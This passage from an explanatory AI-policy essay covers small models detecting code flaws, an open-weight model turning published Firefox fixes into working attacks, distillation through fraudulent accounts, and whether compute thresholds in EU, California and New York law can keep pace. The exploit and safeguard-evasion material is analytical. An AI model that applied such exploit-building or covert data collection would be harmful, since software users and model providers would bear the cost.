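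Only one of the eight models fully worked out a second, subtler flaw. That model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token but has about 120 billion in total. The three models with roughly 20 to 32 billion parameters all failed, and one of them declared the code safe. The tests therefore support a claim about small models only for the easier flaw.

The main objection is that AISLE had shown the models where to look. In a discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, readers pointed out that finding a flaw among a million lines of code is much harder than recognising one in a few lines. Fort acknowledges this, and also that some prompts contained hints and the models had no tools. He argues that a well-designed system around the model can pick out the suspicious code first. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if people believe him, but he also has experience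 building one.

A later test strengthened the objection. When AISLE gave six of the models a repaired version of the first piece of code, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, a model checking a program of 10,000 functions, nearly all of them safe, would raise over 6,600 false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower, because repaired code looks much like the faulty original. Even so, checking the many reports would take skilled people or more computation.

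Leading open-weight models can exploit software flaws as well as recognise them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so this result doesn't settle whether the model could have found the flaws unaided. But it does mean software companies have less time to deliver a fix after publishing it.

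### Distillation without permission

A company can keep its weights secret and still lose part of its lead, because competitors can use its model's answers for distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. Anthropic said it was improving its methods for detecting such collection and sharing what it learned with other companies.

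The figures are Anthropic's own, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the other companies' models gained. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to distil its own reasoning model into smaller ones, so even a fraction of them could make a difference.

Companies can't stop distillation completely, because every useful answer to a customer is also a possible training example. They can hide a model's reasoning, close suspicious accounts and refuse to answer questions on dangerous subjects. Refusals might make distilled models weaker in those subjects. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 in offensive computer security but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This would make sense if Moonshot had learned from models that refuse to help with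 attacks, but it may just have put less effort into this subject.

### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to identify which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold as California and takes effect in January 2027.

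These rules make sense if scale is necessary for training. Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, so the developer and the government can prepare. If scale weren't needed, the rules would miss powerful systems trained with little compute.

Some models below the European training-compute threshold already outperform models above it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which is above the threshold, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Kimi K2.5, a newer model below it, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 scores more than 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. It also scores within 2 points of GPT-5, whose training compute Epoch speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, which could correct some of these cases.

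A fixed threshold also covers more models as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce their workload, but more models with dangerous abilities would then fall below it.

Distillation makes the problem worse. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a 3-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times as many as Hugging Face used for its model of that size. However capable a distilled model of this size became, its own training would almost certainly stay far below both limits.

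New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model. According to JD Supra, this applied if the smaller model had similar capabilities and its compute cost more than $5 million. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed the clause and aligned the definition with California's.

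The clause would not have covered many small models anyway. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model took about 221,000 chip-hours to train. At $3 per chip-hour, a distilled model that took as much training would cost about $660,000, far less than $5 million.

Under the final text from the New York State Senate, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer can therefore cross the limit by adding a lot of reinforcement learning, even if the original run stayed below it. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to create a teacher model, so a student model that starts from its own weights and learns only from a frontier model's answers seems to fall outside the law. Companies that only use or host someone else's model are also outside it, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance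 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The preamble to the EU's Act goes a little further, since it lists generating synthetic data among the activities whose compute counts. This makes less difference than it might seem. If a teacher with 104 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K3 has, writes a trillion tokens for a student, the cost is

2 × 104 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

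or about a fiftieth of the European threshold.

A law could instead add the teacher's whole training run to the student's total. But this rule would put even the tiny models that Eldan and Li trained to tell children's stories above 10²⁵ FLOP, because they learned partly from GPT-4's writing. New York's original requirement of similar capabilities avoided this problem. A law could also drop compute and regulate models by what they can do, which would cover both distilled models and new methods. But someone would then have to test every model that might qualify, and regulators use compute partly because it is much easier to measure.

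Even for the models they cover, the American laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's original Act banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but according to Cooley, the amendments removed that ban. Under the final law, the state can learn more about the largest training runs but has no specific power to stop a dangerous release.

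### If only present methods need scale

Controls on chips and large training runs would work for now, but they could fail suddenly. Byrnes expects a brain-like method that could gain 20 years of experience with about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1/160 of the European compute threshold and 1/1,600 of California's, so laws based on those thresholds wouldn't cover it. Millions of people already own graphics cards that could do part of the computation, and monitoring all of them would be extremely intrusive.

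The outcome would depend on who made the discovery. Large companies employ many researchers, so one of them might make it first and might keep the method secret. It would also gain the most at first, which is an extreme form of the performance effect. With 10²⁶ FLOP, it could repeat Byrnes's training run about 1,600 times, or try to train something much more capable than a person.

A learning algorithm would probably not stay secret, because it may be short enough to fit in a small file or in a researcher's memory. If someone published it, access would spread almost at once instead of over several years. Defenders would have far less warning than they get now from the lag between closed and open-weight models.

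The path might be slower, however, if researchers at first found only a version that used 1,000 times more computation, which Byrnes considers possible. The first general system would then be large enough for governments to notice, and later improvements would gradually reduce the computation it needed. A government that relies on compute limits is in effect assuming that development will follow this path or that every method requires scale.

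### If no large resource is needed

Once a method that needs little compute is widely known, anyone with a good computer could build a general system from scratch, so guarding weights would be pointless. Governments could still punish harmful uses, restrict dangerous materials and help likely targets defend themselves, much as they do with other knowledge that can't be kept secret.

Compute would still matter, because running many copies takes much more of it than running one. Suppose a general system had 30 billion parameters and each copy wrote 50 tokens a second. A million copies would need

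2 × 30 × 10⁹ × 50 × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

At the average speed of Hugging Face's H100 chips during training, this would take 12,000 of them, and chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text. Someone at home might run one copy or a few dozen, while the owner of a data centre could use a million for a research project or to check the world's software for flaws. Cheap general systems would therefore spread ability much more evenly than they spread the total amount of work people can do, and the owners of large data centres would keep much of their economic power.

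Running more copies of a model could also help defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with a lot of compute could run more or faster copies to protect others, even after their models were no longer the best. This works best where defence consists of searching, as with software flaws, because defenders who search more thoroughly than attackers can find and repair the flaws first. It works less well in biology, where a single copy of a model that predicts how proteins behave might be enough to help someone design a toxin, while a million copies of a better model might still not find a cure.
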